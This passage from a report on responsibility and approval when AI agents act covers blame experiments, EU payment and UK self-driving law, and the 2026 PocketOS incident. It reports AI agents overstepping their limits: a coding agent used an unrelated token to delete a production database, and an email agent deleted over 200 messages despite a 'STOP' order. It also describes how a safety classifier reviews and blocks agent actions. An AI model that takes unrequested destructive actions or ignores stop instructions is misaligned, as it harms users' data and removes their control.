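Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied an earlier step, in which a person tells a computer what to do and it acts. They distinguished the immediate feeling of having caused something from a considered judgement afterwards. They measured the feeling using intentional binding, an illusion in which people who deliberately cause something tend to perceive the action and its result as closer together in time than they were.

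In the second experiment, people played a simple game in which a character moved left or right to win or lose points. Sometimes the player pressed an arrow key, a computer voice repeated the direction, and the character moved that way. Other times, the player pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Players estimated how much time had passed between these events, and later rated how much they had caused the movement.

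Players underestimated the time between pressing a key and hearing the voice, which suggests they felt they had caused the voice. They did not underestimate the time between the voice and the movement, whichever key they had pressed. But when asked directly, they mostly said that they had caused the movement if they had chosen its direction, and that they had not if the computer had chosen it. An earlier experiment, with a less meaningful task, also found no sign that people felt they had caused the final movement.

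The ratings are easier to interpret than the time estimates. The second interval began with the computer's voice, so players were judging the time between two of the computer's actions. They might have perceived that time accurately and still felt that they had caused the movement. The ratings suggest that people accept a result as their own when their instruction determined it. If that applies to agents, a user who types "delete the branch called test-2" would probably feel more responsible for the deletion than one who types "clean up old branches" and lets the agent choose.

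Didion and colleagues recommend adding some friction so that people stop to consider their responsibility before a computer acts. The experiments didn't test this, and the browser warnings that people clicked through suggest extra clicks alone would achieve little. Accepting responsibility may not change what people do either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which respondents said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong.

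### Disliking what the agent did well

People may object to an agent's action even when the result is good. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent did something competently but without the user's final authorisation. They asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can send email and change files. In one task, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor without showing the student a draft. The email actually went to a test account.

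| Average rating out of 5 | Email task | Range across the other four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent succeeded | 3.70 | 4.30–4.80 |
| I trusted it | 3.10 | 3.80–3.95 |
| I wanted it to ask before acting | 4.65 | 2.40–2.85 |

All 20 students said sending the email without confirmation was the riskiest part of the task. One admitted telling the agent to send it, but still thought it should have waited for someone to review the draft. Another said the agent "did a good job" but thought sending the email without checking it first was risky. On a separate planning task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them, though the schedule in it was useful.

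High stakes alone don't explain the students' reaction to the email. They were much less concerned about being asked first when the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit, even though a mistake could have hurt their grade. There, the agent only gave advice, which they could check before submitting anything, whereas the email had already reached someone else and they couldn't take it back. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

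The ratings alone don't show regret about successful work, because students also thought the agent had done worst on the email task. The comments are better evidence, since some students praised the email but still objected to how the agent had sent it. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and nobody used a version of the agent that asked for approval first. The study therefore shows that people want approval prompts before irreversible actions, but it can't show whether they would read them, and they might stop reading them after many sessions.

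### Whom observers blame

After something goes wrong, other people also decide who was responsible. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with a fictional story in which an AI system hacks a bank and steals millions of dollars. They varied how much of the plan came from the user, Henry Brown, and how much from the AI. Participants in Britain and the United States rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. These were the averages in the second experiment:

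| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user told the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack the bank | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack the bank | 49 | 73 |

Ratings of how far each party had caused the theft followed the same pattern. Blame moved from the user to the AI once the AI chose the method, but giving the AI more freedom beyond that made almost no difference. People still rated the user's blame at 49 out of 100 in the last version, where he had asked for nothing illegal and had only told the AI that he hoped to raise money for a political campaign.

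Participants judged people more harshly than AI systems for the same choice. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person for money and the person decided to hack the bank, the person's blame rose to 94 and the AI's fell to about 25.

Adding other parties to the story mainly helped the user. In one experiment, the AI's developer had skipped safety tests that could have revealed the danger. People rated the developer about as much a cause of the theft as the AI, and they rated the user lower than when the story had no developer. Ratings of the AI hardly changed. Another experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user's request was innocent, his blame rating fell from 50 to 28, although his own part was the same. These ratings come from separate groups of participants, but they suggest that people might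 also blame a user less if they knew that a separate automated approver had allowed the agent's action.

None of these stories included an approval step, and participants were told exactly who had chosen what, which the Bashi records could not show. When the cause is unclear, people may blame the person more readily. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,800 people in four studies a story about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans, without saying which member was at fault. Participants held a human team member more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points out of 100, even when they imagined themselves as the human member. The data best fitted the explanation that participants saw the AI as having less freedom to decide.

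This is compatible with the drone experiment, in which people felt less responsible when they had only one option, because the two studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared working with an AI to working with a person, while Faas and colleagues compared having one option to having several. The results suggest that a person who approves an agent's only proposal might feel little responsibility for it while other people hold her largely responsible. No experiment here measured both how responsible the approver felt and how responsible others held her for the same approval.

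Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who is blamed for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation. An approval recorded under the technical lead's name could expose him to the same kind of blame. He would deserve some of the blame at Bashi, because he chose to let agents use his account, but that is a different fault from reading a bad change and approving it.

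An experiment with mock jurors shows how blame placed on an AI can shift to the people around it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault for harm involving AI between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

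One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI could no longer be blamed, the same participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though it had deployed the AI. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault, at least part of that fault moved to the user or the victim. In many of these, everyone's share rose in proportion. By a stricter measure that allows for this, the user or the victim received extra fault in 26 of 95 judgements.

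In one of the cases, an AI system deleted a business's data. A participant gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had done so "without checking with anyone first". The experiment didn't vary whether someone had approved the deletion, so it can't show how much of that 65% the participant would have assigned instead to a user who had clicked "allow".

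## Bank payments and automated cars: rules for when the person is no longer asked

The mock jurors had little to guide them in dividing fault for an AI's mistake. European payment law settles part of that question in advance. If a bank approves a payment without requiring the customer to confirm it, and the payment is fraudulent, the customer doesn't bear the loss. Britain has passed a comparable rule for people in self-driving cars. Two American crashes show who was blamed when the person in the driver's seat was still supposed to be watching.

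### What the bank asks

*Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), usually called the second Payment Services Directive, requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments that a customer starts. The customer must prove who she is with at least two independent elements, normally from different categories: something she knows (a PIN), something she has (a phone) or something she is (a fingerprint). For an online purchase, the authentication must also be linked to a specific amount and payee, so a thief who intercepts a code can't use it for a different payment.

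This step seems to work better than most of the prompts described so far. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the agreed text of the directive's successor, cites a European Commission evaluation which concluded that strong authentication had been "highly successful in reducing fraud". This is probably because its main protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A thief who has a card number but not the owner's phone fails the check even if the owner is asleep.

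The customer's attention matters more when a fraudster persuades her to approve the payment herself. Her screen shows the amount and the payee, but she may believe her bank has asked her to move the money. The Council's text acknowledges that fraudsters can take control of the whole consent process, including authentication.

### When software may skip the question

Technical standards in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) let a bank leave out strong authentication when its software judges an online payment to be low-risk. The conditions, which Lexaris reproduces, include a check in real time for signs such as unusual spending or an unfamiliar device. The bank's recent fraud rate must also be low enough for the size of the payment. The ceilings are in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017):

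| Payment of up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A bank can't use this exemption for payments above €500. Up to that limit, a bank with less fraud may approve larger payments without asking the customer. A bank whose fraud rate exceeds a ceiling for two quarters in a row has to stop using the exemption for the payments that ceiling covers. These rules resemble the earned autonomy that Bengio and colleagues recommended for AI agents, but they add a way to lose that autonomy.

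The article on *Calculation of fraud rates* defines the rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type. A bank with €25,000 of fraud in €50 million of online card payments has a rate of 0.05%, so it may skip authentication for card payments of up to €250. The bank must count a fraud even if it later recovers the money.

The official rate differs from a miss rate, which is the share of attempted fraud that the checks let through. If fraudsters attempted only €30,000 of payments at that bank, its checks let through 83% of the fraud by value. The bank would still qualify, because few people tried to defraud its customers. The official rate is the sensible one for deciding how much fraud society will tolerate. It is a much weaker measure of whether the software can recognise a fraud, which is what matters if criminals start to target the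 bank.

The rate also combines the payments that customers authenticated with the ones they didn't. If half of the €50 million went through without authentication, and €22,500 of that was fraudulent, the rate for those payments would be 0.09%, above the ceiling of 0.06%. The bank would still qualify because the authenticated half had so little fraud. A regulator would need the two rates separately to judge how well the software was working.

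### A disputed payment of €240

Under Article 73 of the directive, a customer who reports a payment she didn't authorise is normally entitled to an immediate refund, by the end of the next business day at the latest. Article 74 sets out when she must bear some or all of the loss. If her card or phone was lost or stolen, she may have to pay up to €50, according to Better Regulation's *Payer's liability for unauthorised payment transactions*, but not if she couldn't have detected the theft before the payment. If she was grossly negligent, she can lose the whole amount.

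Under Article 74(2), a customer whose bank didn't require strong authentication bears no loss "unless the payer has acted fraudulently". Even gross negligence no longer makes her liable.

Suppose a thief steals Marta's phone and uses her card details to buy a €240 camera online. In one version, the bank's software decides that the payment looks normal and lets it through. In the other, the bank asks for authentication, and the thief passes because he has the phone and knows the passcode. This is what Marta loses:

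| Marta's part in it | Bank didn't ask | Bank asked, and the thief passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She couldn't have noticed the theft in time | €0 | €0 |
| She could have noticed it | €0 | Up to €50 |
| She was grossly negligent, for example by keeping the passcode with the phone | €0 | €240 |
| She was in on the fraud | €240 | €240 |

The two middle rows show how the approval step changes Marta's legal position. Her carelessness and the thief's dishonesty are the same in both columns, but she can lose money only if the bank asked for approval.

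Even if the bank asked for approval, a record of that approval doesn't settle who made the decision, as was also true at Bashi AI. Under the successor regulation, if Marta denies authorising a payment, a record of successful authentication won't necessarily be enough to prove that she authorised it or was grossly negligent. The bank must produce supporting evidence, and must invite her to explain what happened before it decides against her. The directive already has a similar rule on proof.

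The customer is worst off when someone deceives her into approving the payment herself. The directive generally gives her no refund because she authorised the payment. Under the successor regulation, consumers will get a refund if a fraudster tricked them by posing as their bank, provided that they report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police and weren't grossly negligent. The regulation doesn't cover every scam because, according to the Council's text, refunding all fraud would cost payment companies too much and might make customers less vigilant.

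The argument about vigilance has some force when a customer sees a payment and can refuse it, but much less when the bank's software never shows it to her. She could still have looked after her phone better, but she had no chance to check the payment before it went through.

### The party that decides also pays

Article 74(2) gives the bank good reason to consider when to ask. An average €240 payment at a fraud rate of 0.06% carries an expected loss of about 14 cents. If asking made even one customer in a thousand abandon a €240 purchase, the lost sales would average 24 cents per payment, so the bank and the shop together could easily be better off skipping the question. For a payment with a 5% chance of being fraudulent, the expected loss is €12, and asking is clearly better. The earlier rule, that a check is worth its cost when *pL* exceeds *c*, works best when whoever decides whether to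 check also bears the loss *L*. Banks can pass on some of the cost through fees, but this is harder for a bank that judges risk less well than its rivals.

Two banks take part in a card payment, and either can apply some of the exemptions from authentication. Someone complained in a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA) that the directive didn't make clear whether liability depended on which bank applied the exemption. In a separate answer, the EBA confirmed that only the bank applying the risk exemption needs a low enough fraud rate. Under the successor regulation, liability also depends on which bank applied the exemption. If the shop's bank skipped authentication, it must repay the customer's bank for the loss. The customer only has to deal with their own bank.

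The new text also requires a bank to suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, and normally to contact the customer with enough information for her to understand the risk. Yan's participants, by contrast, got no explanation with the actions that the model escalated to them. If the bank fails to suspend a suspicious payment, the customer bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. The fact that a payment is unusual isn't enough on its own to justify suspicion, which should keep banks from questioning customers about every holiday purchase. For instant transfers, which must go through within seconds, the bank makes the decision itself and doesn't have to consult the customer.

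### Payments that an AI agent starts

The successor regulation isn't law yet. Member states' ambassadors approved the agreed text on 22 April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council formally adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). At the start of November, the text still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication. Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so banks will work under the directive until at least late 2028.

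The new articles on strong authentication and unauthorised payments contain no special rule for AI agents. They apply to an agent only as far as lawyers can fit it into categories meant for people and shops. Ashurst, a law firm, thinks strong authentication is required when an agent starts a payment for a customer or sets up a mandate that lets a merchant charge her later. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, says the present requirements "were designed for human-initiated payments" and expects that new rules on consent will be needed.

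For example, Marta might ask a shopping agent to find a printer for up to €150 and buy it overnight. Authentication for an online payment has to match a specific amount and payee, and she knows neither when she goes to bed. If the bank wakes her to confirm, there is little point in delegating the purchase. If she uses the agent for thirty small purchases a week, she will probably start confirming them without reading them. The bank could use the risk exemption, but its software would check for unusual spending patterns and devices, and it might flag a purchase made at three in the morning from a data centre as fraud.

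With a mandate, a customer authenticates only once, when she sets it up, and the merchant can then start later payments without involving her. This suits subscriptions but fits a shopping agent badly, because the agent acts for the buyer and may choose a shop she has never used.

Liability is even less settled. Article 74(2) protects customers from payments they didn't authorise. If the agent buys a €140 printer that doesn't work with Marta's computer, the bank can argue that she authorised it by telling the agent to spend up to €150, while she can argue that she authorised only a printer she could use. This is overreach again, and Ashurst says it remains unclear who is liable if an agent exceeds its mandate or misreads its instructions. Freshfields (2026) asks whether payment companies can make sure that an agent's payments match the payer's instructions. A bank sees the amount, the shop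 and the device, but usually not the customer's conversation with the agent.

Some existing protections could help. Where a merchant starts the payment and the customer didn't agree to an exact amount, she can claim a refund within eight weeks if the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. That would cover an agent that accepted an unexpectedly high price, but not one that bought the wrong item. The successor regulation will also let customers set spending limits. Raising a limit remotely will require strong authentication and, by default, will take effect only after four hours. Legislators intended the delay to guard against fraud, but it would work just as well against an agent that tried to raise the limit itself.

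### The Uber crash in Tempe

Automated cars are a harder case than bank payments because their mistakes can kill people, while a bank can refund €240. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

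The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such accidents, reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path, partly because Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because false alarms had been causing unnecessary braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

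Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on her phone. The investigators found that she had spent about a third of the journey looking down, including most of the last six seconds. She looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The Board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of adequate ways to deal with their complacency. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. The Board also criticised Arizona for overseeing the tests too loosely.

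Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death.

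### Was the driver a moral crumple zone?

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares people who take the blame for an automated system's failure to the crumple zone of a car. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but Elish argued that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system, and the reputation of those behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator. Her main examples were the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. She argued that public accounts of both concentrated on operators' errors and gave too little weight to the design of the systems the operators were struggling to understand.

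The term fits only if the operator had little control over what happened and received more blame than that control justifies. The facts in Tempe only partly meet these conditions.

By any ordinary standard, Vasquez deserves some blame. She had a working brake pedal and steering wheel, and she needed only to watch the road. That was simpler than diagnosing a baffling machine, as the crew of flight 447 had to, or judging a command she couldn't understand. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the programme and had looked down at work messages, but reading them would still have taken her eyes off the road.

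She had no control over the rest. Uber chose to have one person in the car, switch off the emergency braking, delay its own system's braking and leave the recordings unwatched. It also gave her the kind of uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge had warned about 35 years earlier. A company that relies on a person's attention as its last safeguard should check whether that person is paying attention.

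The term describes the criminal case better than the investigation. The Board spread responsibility across the driver, the company and the state, while the courts dealt only with the driver. The prosecutor may still have been right about Uber, because it is easier to show that a company made bad safety decisions than to prove that it committed a crime. The different senses of "responsible" also applied to different parties. Several parties caused the death and had failed in a duty to prevent it, the company paid compensation, and the driver was convicted.

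A clearer case would be a safety driver who was watching the road but missed the danger because hundreds of uneventful hours had dulled her reactions. Because of her phone, Vasquez's case is a poor test of whether the law would treat such a driver fairly.

### How a jury divided the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury, unlike a criminal court, can assign each party a percentage of the fault. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went straight through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

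Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. Autopilot's instructions required him to keep watching the road, and he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, had done too little to make sure they paid attention, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

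In August 2025, the jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had settled separately with the plaintiffs, and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal, and asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, leaving the judgment of about $243 million against Tesla in place pending appeal.

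The division seems reasonable if McGee's inattention was the larger failing but one that Tesla should have foreseen. Another jury could easily have chosen different numbers, though, and this verdict came more than six years after the crash. Percentages give a fairer picture of shared responsibility than one conviction does, but neither a driver buying such a car nor its manufacturer can know them in advance.

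### Britain's user-in-charge

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle in advance who is responsible. Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it or the road in order to step in. A company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", must put itself forward as responsible for how the car drives. The government's safety principles must aim for these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

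While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is its "user-in-charge". She can't be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the car is driven, so she can't be prosecuted as the driver if it runs a red light or hits a cyclist. She is still responsible for things she controls, such as insurance and whether the passengers wear seat belts. She must also stay fit to drive, because the car may signal her to take over.

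That request is called a transition demand, and her immunity ends when the time allowed for responding runs out. This raises Bainbridge's other problem, because somebody who has been reading for forty minutes has to understand a traffic situation quickly, perhaps with skills she now seldom uses. The Act therefore requires the car to give her enough time, and to cope safely if she doesn't respond. An agent can wait if nobody answers its approval prompt, but a car on a motorway has to slow down and stop somewhere.

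The company takes on continuing duties in exchange. It must keep the car up to the approved standard and share safety information with regulators, who can fine it, order it to put things right or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, including for senior managers. The Act also restricts marketing that could lead people to think an ordinary car can drive itself. Such marketing was part of the complaint against Tesla.

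Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. An injured cyclist doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer doesn't have to pay the person in charge of the car if the accident happened only because she let it drive itself when that wasn't appropriate.

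The user-in-charge's protection isn't yet available. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, and brought forward to spring 2026 only the part that permits pilot schemes for taxi-like and bus-like services.

Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have had this immunity. Uber's car was a prototype that needed a safety driver, and Tesla sold Autopilot as assistance for a driver who kept watching. The Act leaves such drivers with all of a driver's responsibilities. This is its biggest limitation, because partly automated cars depend on constant human monitoring, which people do poorly. The Act does at least set a clear boundary, since a company can't rely on a driver's attention for safety and also advertise that she doesn't need to watch the road.

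### What the company gives in return

In both schemes, the user is no longer asked, and someone else accepts liability in exchange. A bank that skips authentication bears the loss from fraud. The company behind a self-driving car takes on legal duties for how the car drives, and an insurer pays the victims. The user remains responsible for what she can still control, such as her own honesty or her fitness to take over the driving.

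Banks take on responsibility more fully than car companies do when the person is no longer asked. A bank's loss is financial, falls on it automatically, and happens often enough for the bank to learn from it. When a car company breaches its duties, a regulator has to notice the breach and decide to act. But the British scheme requires each kind of car to be approved before anyone can stop watching the road, whereas a bank mainly has to keep its fraud rate down.

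Both sets of rules also depend on establishing afterwards whether the machine or the person was in control. A bank knows whether it asked for authentication, and a self-driving car can record when its system was on. Control is harder to establish when an agent acts on a loosely worded request, because the dispute may be about what the user meant. Marta's bank can show that it never asked her about the printer, but that doesn't settle whether she wanted it.

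## A deleted company database: who answers under contracts and AI law

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small American company that provides software for car rental firms to manage bookings and payments. No rule settled in advance who would bear the loss, as European payment law does when a bank skips authentication. To recover its losses, PocketOS would have to rely on its contracts with suppliers, ordinary negligence law or newer laws on AI and software.

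### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He explains that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by the company Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the company's systems used for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

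To do that, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that lets a program send commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the volume holding live customer data was gone.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup, and he spent the day helping his customers rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

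Nobody had asked for a deletion, so this was clearly overreach. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will write something plausible whether or not that is what led to the mistake. The safety rule the agent quoted was also about destructive git commands, which change a project's version history, and the deletion wasn't a git command. The request itself, which Crane and Railway both reproduce, is much better evidence.

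### Was anyone asked?

Crane complained that there was "no confirmation step", and Railway agrees that its API carried out the deletion immediately. But Cursor could also have paused for approval before sending the request, and Crane doesn't mention which approval setting he was using. *Where is the terminal command allowlist?*, a thread on Cursor's forum from around that time, mentions a setting called "Ask every time" and another that ran commands automatically in a sandbox.

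ICAEW, a British accountancy body, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent and could do nothing to stop it. His own post doesn't mention this, and even if he was monitoring the agent, that wouldn't show whether he saw an approval prompt. He might have let all commands run automatically, approved this type of command earlier, or clicked "allow" on this one. Any request he saw would have included the word `volumeDelete`, which might have alarmed a careful reader. But it would have identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, without showing that it held live data.

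Soon afterwards, on 22 May, Cursor stopped offering "Ask Every Time" to new users, and a week later it made Auto-review the recommended default, according to its *Run Modes*. Users can still get a prompt for each command by choosing another mode and leaving its list of approved actions empty. Auto-review runs most shell commands in a sandbox where it can, and sends riskier calls to a classifier. This classifier can read files on the user's computer, such as a script that a command would run, whereas Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive file contents.

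If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another approach. Cursor shows the user a prompt only if the agent still evaluates the action as sensible, so the agent that proposed the action also determines whether the user hears that it was blocked.

Auto-review might have stopped the PocketOS deletion. The sandbox doesn't allow Railway's address by default, so the request would normally have gone to the classifier. The classifier would then have had to recognise the web request as an unwanted deletion. Cursor's separate protection against deleting files probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent deleted nothing on Crane's computer. Cursor warns in its documentation that the classifier can make mistakes but gives no miss rate.

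### Where the accounts conflict

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", able to do anything, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

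Crane seems to have been wrong that tokens couldn't be limited to an environment. But PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe an ordinary token with that limit. A token limited to the production environment might still have let the agent delete the production volume.

They also gave different accounts of the backups. Crane found that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared with it. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the database from its disaster backups, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS got "all their data" back.

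How long the recovery took depends on when you start counting. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the data was recovered 30 minutes after Cooper got involved. But Crane's original post says Crane messaged Cooper publicly within ten minutes of noticing the deletion, and it quotes a reply from Cooper. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible.

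Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they affected all its customers. He left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. He said little about his own decisions, except that he would never have stored the token in that file had he known what it could do. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a powerful token and an old part of Railway's API that lacked the usual delay before a deletion. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report includes no reply from either.

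Railway now gives customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its API, as it already did for deletions made on its website. This would have helped PocketOS more reliably than a prompt, because it works even if nobody was paying attention when the agent acted.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Two months earlier, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using an agent, OpenClaw, to manage her email. She had told it to wait for her approval, but it acted anyway. Willison reproduces her post, which quotes her instruction to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to."

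The agent had followed Yue's instructions for weeks on a small test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026). Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary to save space. Yue reported that compaction lost her instruction. When the agent began deleting emails, she sent it messages from her phone, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it continued. She had to run to the computer it was using, and by then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

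Nothing outside the model enforced Yue's instruction. An approval prompt built into the software would have halted each deletion whether or not the model remembered it. Claude Code users face the same problem if they write "don't push" in a conversation instead of setting a rule. Fortune (2026) described Yue as "caught out", although she had clearly told the agent what not to do. She could fairly be criticised for trusting it with her real inbox, but not for authorising the deletions.

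Crane drew a similar conclusion from his own case. He wants services to require confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message. The text message is better because an agent can type a name, but frequent messages could cause approval fatigue.

### What the vendors' contracts make users accept

The contracts matter first because they can limit a claim however badly the product performed. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, in the version available on 1 September 2026, a user who enables a feature that runs code "without manual review or confirmation" accepts all the risks, including data loss, and is "solely responsible for any impact resulting from use of this feature". This clause may have changed since. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, has a version dated 3 September and now lists the clause among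 those it published and later withheld.

If similar terms applied in April, the clause would cover PocketOS only if Crane had turned on automatic execution, and he hasn't said whether he did. The clause is harder to apply to Auto-review. A classifier's check isn't manual review, so the clause seems to cover actions the classifier allows. But a user who keeps the recommended setting could argue that she never enabled anything. That argument might not help her much, because another clause makes users bear all the risks of using Cursor's suggestions.

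Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) don't distinguish between actions that users approve and actions that a classifier allows. Users are "responsible for all Inputs" they submit "and all Actions", meaning whatever Claude does on their behalf. Under the terms, users should also not rely on actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". In auto mode, a user can usually check an action only after it has run, which is too late if it permanently deleted something.

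Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave it to business customers to decide where human review is appropriate. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 similarly tell users to check output, with human review where appropriate. All these companies also cap what they will pay:

| Terms | Maximum damages |
| --- | --- |
| Cursor, standard terms | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
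| Anthropic, consumer terms | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, business terms | Twelve months' fees, with nothing for lost data or profits |
| OpenAI, consumer terms of December 2024 | Twelve months' fees for the service or $100, whichever is greater |

Suppose PocketOS paid Cursor $200 a month under the standard terms, and the deletion cost it $40,000 in staff time and refunds. Even if PocketOS proved Cursor was at fault, it could recover at most $1,200, or 3% of its loss. It might recover less, because the terms also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. A large company might have negotiated a better contract.

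PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic for this work. In that case, Anthropic's liability cap might not apply, but PocketOS also couldn't sue Anthropic for breach of contract. It would probably have to sue for negligence, and American courts often reject such claims between businesses when the losses are purely financial.

PocketOS's claim against Railway would depend on Railway's contract. Crane's best argument may be that Railway advertised volume backups as protection against data loss but stored them where one deletion could remove everything. The recovery would reduce the damages, though not to zero, because PocketOS still had to operate for a weekend without its recent data.

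Caps on damages have legal limits. In California, for instance, a contract can't limit a company's liability for fraud or deliberate harm. Crane complains that Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from destroying production systems. To avoid the cap by claiming fraud, he would have to prove that Cursor knowingly misled its customers. He cites a member of Cursor's team who, in December 2025, acknowledged a critical bug in another safeguard. That shows Cursor knew its safeguards could fail, but it is well short of proof of fraud.

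### California's AB 316

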